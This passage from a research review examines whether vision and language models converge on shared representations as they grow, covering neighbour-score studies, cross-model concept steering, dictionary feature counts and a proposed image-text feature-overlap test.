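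In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending the original trend. They suspected that the short, often uninformative Wikipedia captions were hiding it, so they tested 21 language models on several collections of 1,024 captioned pictures, with DINOv3 as the vision model. The table shows how strongly the neighbour score correlated with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

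| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 |

The trend was stronger with carefully written captions, and shortening them weakened it only slightly. But scores on a set of school-level math word problems had no significant relationship with agreement.

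This only partly answers the criticism. Herbst and colleagues included older models such as BLOOMZ and the first Llama, so their correlation could be high even if the newest models had levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested the newer models separately. Both teams also used about a thousand items here, so the results with DOCCI concern broad groups.

Comparing language models within one family removes some of the differences between them besides size. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on text alone. They gave each model a caption, told it to imagine seeing the scene, and averaged its activations over the 128 tokens it wrote in response. With this prompt, the larger models' representations were more similar to those of the image model DINOv2. Isola and Cheung had also worked on the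 original hypothesis.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, the prompt to "see" raised agreement with the vision model and lowered agreement with a model of sounds, while a prompt to "hear" did the reverse. Removing sensory words from the generated text reduced the agreement. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the details had to suit the scene.

But the models wrote different texts, which makes it harder to compare them by size. Given a caption that only named a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the largest model went on to describe fried rice, an omelette and toppings. If larger models are better at guessing what a picture probably shows, their texts contain more of the picture's information, and richer captions are known to raise the score. Wang and colleagues' result could therefore come from better descriptions, even if larger models don't represent the same description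 in a more picture-like way. Giving every model the same description, written by the largest one, would distinguish between the two explanations.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) gives better evidence about what the agreement between vision and language models consists of than about whether it grows with model size. He, Trott and Khosla tested how well a weighted sum of one model's activations could predict the other's. Turning photographs grey or rotating them slightly made the predictions only a little worse, but removing the objects made them much worse in both directions. Scrambling the words of the captions made the language model's activations harder to predict. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same picture improved the predictions, and so did averaging those of several pictures for the same caption.

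These results indicate that the models represent content similarly, and that much of the mismatch comes from the details of particular captions and pictures. With more training data, one type of vision model became more similar to language models, but another type became less similar.

### Training pairs and the limits of data

A small model trained on suitable examples can outscore a much larger one. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text models to produce similar vectors for two descriptions of the same scene. One of these models, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.154. On the same texts, a model trained to predict the next token needed about 42 times as many examples as one trained on pairs of descriptions to reach the same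 score.

They also prove that two models trained this way, one on each modality, would learn the same arrangement up to a rotation if their training pairs connected the same states of the world. Like the proof by Huh and colleagues, this assumes that a description fully determines the scene. In practice, the result shows that a high score doesn't require a large model. The pairs identify which sentences describe the same scene, whereas a model trained on next-token prediction has to learn this from ordinary text.

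Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no amount of scale will remove the mismatch, because it comes from the data. In one example, two captions about a small bird on a branch had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the photographs they described had a similarity of −0.06. Over many pairs of items, image similarity and caption similarity typically differed 3.3 times as much as the similarities from two text models did. Relative to the same baseline, the difference was 1.3 times as large for two vision models and 2.9 times as large even for CLIP's own image and text encoders.

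They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", using averaged pictures of each concept for the vision models. Each text model had the right answer in its top ten guesses more than 75% of the time, while each vision model did so less than 45% of the time. If an analogy holds exactly in one model but not in the other, no linear map can match all the concepts exactly.

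This makes exact convergence implausible for ordinary captions, but it doesn't rule out an approximate match that improves with model size. The linear layer that let GPT-J describe pictures from CLIP's encodings shows that an approximate match can be useful.

### Why similar models and shared features are separate questions

A pair of models could have a perfect neighbour score without sharing any features. The score compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions. Applying the same rotation to all the caption vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the score. If a network placed pictures along one set of directions and text along a perpendicular set, with the same arrangement in both, its score would be 1, but the cosine between a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" would be 0.

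Conversely, the score can be low even when text and images share many features. In the example with 1.1 million items, each category could have its own latent that fires on all its pictures and captions and on nothing else. These would be ideal multimodal features, but the score for ten neighbours would still be about 0.0009, because the latents contain no information about how to order the members of a category. The low scores that Koepke and colleagues found in large collections are therefore compatible with many shared features for broad concepts.

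Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models reached neighbour scores above 0.3 on DOCCI and COCO, higher than the scores of CLIP's and SigLIP 2's own image and text encoders. Yet CLIP can match a picture to its caption without further training, while two separately trained models can't do this until someone finds a way to map one model's vectors onto the other's.

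High agreement could still make shared features easier to learn. If a vision encoder and a language model already arrange concepts alike, a simple adapter can connect them. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions of each model capture most of the agreement, although a language model has thousands. An adapter might need to match only a small part of the two spaces, but nobody has shown that these dimensions correspond to the multimodal features found with dictionaries.

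### Single concepts in models of different sizes

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether separate models agree on individual concepts. For each word, they calculated the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

$$v_t = J^{T} u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at its output, and $J$ describes how small changes at the chosen layer affect the last layer, averaged over many inputs. They did this for several language models and for the image positions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images. They then found the rotation that best mapped the directions from one model onto those from the other, using 1,446 words, and tested it on words they had left out.

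For example, they took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it and added it at the image positions of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then identified the dog as an elephant. When they added the direction to only one half of a picture with two dogs, usually only the answer about that half changed. This never worked with a rotation fitted to shuffled words.

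The success rate didn't rise with the size of the model that received the directions. It was 84% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 77% for the 4- and 8-billion versions. The test used only 24 pairs of objects, so it could have missed a small effect of size.

These directions are constructed to promote words, so they could act like the "say smile" feature in Claude, without affecting what the model perceives. Murphy and Brostow therefore also asked about visual attributes without naming the object. With the direction added, 74% of the answers fit the new object, compared with 6% without it. This suggests that the direction affects more than the choice of noun.

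OpenAI's researchers found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined, and Anthropic found features that link words and drawings in models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. Such units therefore aren't limited to the largest models, but neither finding includes a count that shows whether their share grows with model size. Lee and colleagues found that the angles between image and text directions were similar in larger versions of the same models.

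Dhimoïla and colleagues came closer to counting what text and images share, using dictionaries. Before they rewarded sharing, shared latents were involved in more of the similarity between pictures and captions in the larger versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP than in the smaller ones. But for the smaller CLIP model, changing the type of dictionary changed the figure about as much as moving to the larger model did.

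### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Dictionary size also affects which features researchers can find. Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts, such as particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, had a feature in each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The more often a concept appeared in the training data, the more likely it was to have its own feature, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

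A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of latents that ever fire. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million latents fired, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have that chance. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents that fire.

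A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model might represent the others with a combination of features, or with directions of their own that aren't in the dictionary.

This could create a false trend with model size. Suppose a small model and a large model both have a multimodal feature for a bird that appears once in 4 million tokens. If the small model's dictionary has 1 million working latents and the large model's has 10 million, probably only the large model's dictionary will give the bird its own latent. A researcher who counted latents would conclude that the larger model had learned to share one more concept between text and images.

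Using dictionaries of the same size wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a larger model may represent more concepts, which would have to fit into the same number of latents. It would be better to train dictionaries of several sizes for each model and compare how the number of shared features grows with dictionary size. Researchers could also start from a fixed list of concepts that can appear in pictures. If a concept had no latent, they could estimate its direction from the average activations for pictures and text about it.

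### A test borrowed from languages

Anthropic has already made a similar comparison between languages. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, took paragraphs on many topics and translated them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded which features became active anywhere in the text. They then measured the overlap between two versions of the same paragraph as

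$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features in the two languages. If the English version activates 60 features, the French version activates 50, and 30 of these are the same, the overlap is $30/80$, or about 0.38. Some features fire on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

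The overlap in features between languages was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for pairs of languages with different alphabets. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. This shows that sharing can grow with size, at least between forms of text, although comparing two models can't show how steadily it grows.

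No one seems to have published the same test for images and text across several sizes of one model family. Photographs paired with detailed descriptions would replace the translations, and photographs paired with unrelated descriptions would give the baseline. The overlap formula would need to change, because a photograph contains far more than its description. If a photograph activates 200 features and its description activates 40, the overlap can't exceed $40/200 = 0.2$, even if the photograph activates all 40 of the description's features. A fairer measure would be the share of the description's features that the photograph also activates.

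The open dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* would make such a test possible for the Gemma 3 models that accept images, which have between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Because these dictionaries were trained on text, researchers would also have to check how well they reconstruct activations at image positions in each model. Kravets and colleagues found that this fit differed between Llama and Gemma 2. If it also varied with model size, the measured overlap between text and image features could change with size even if the true proportion of shared features did not.
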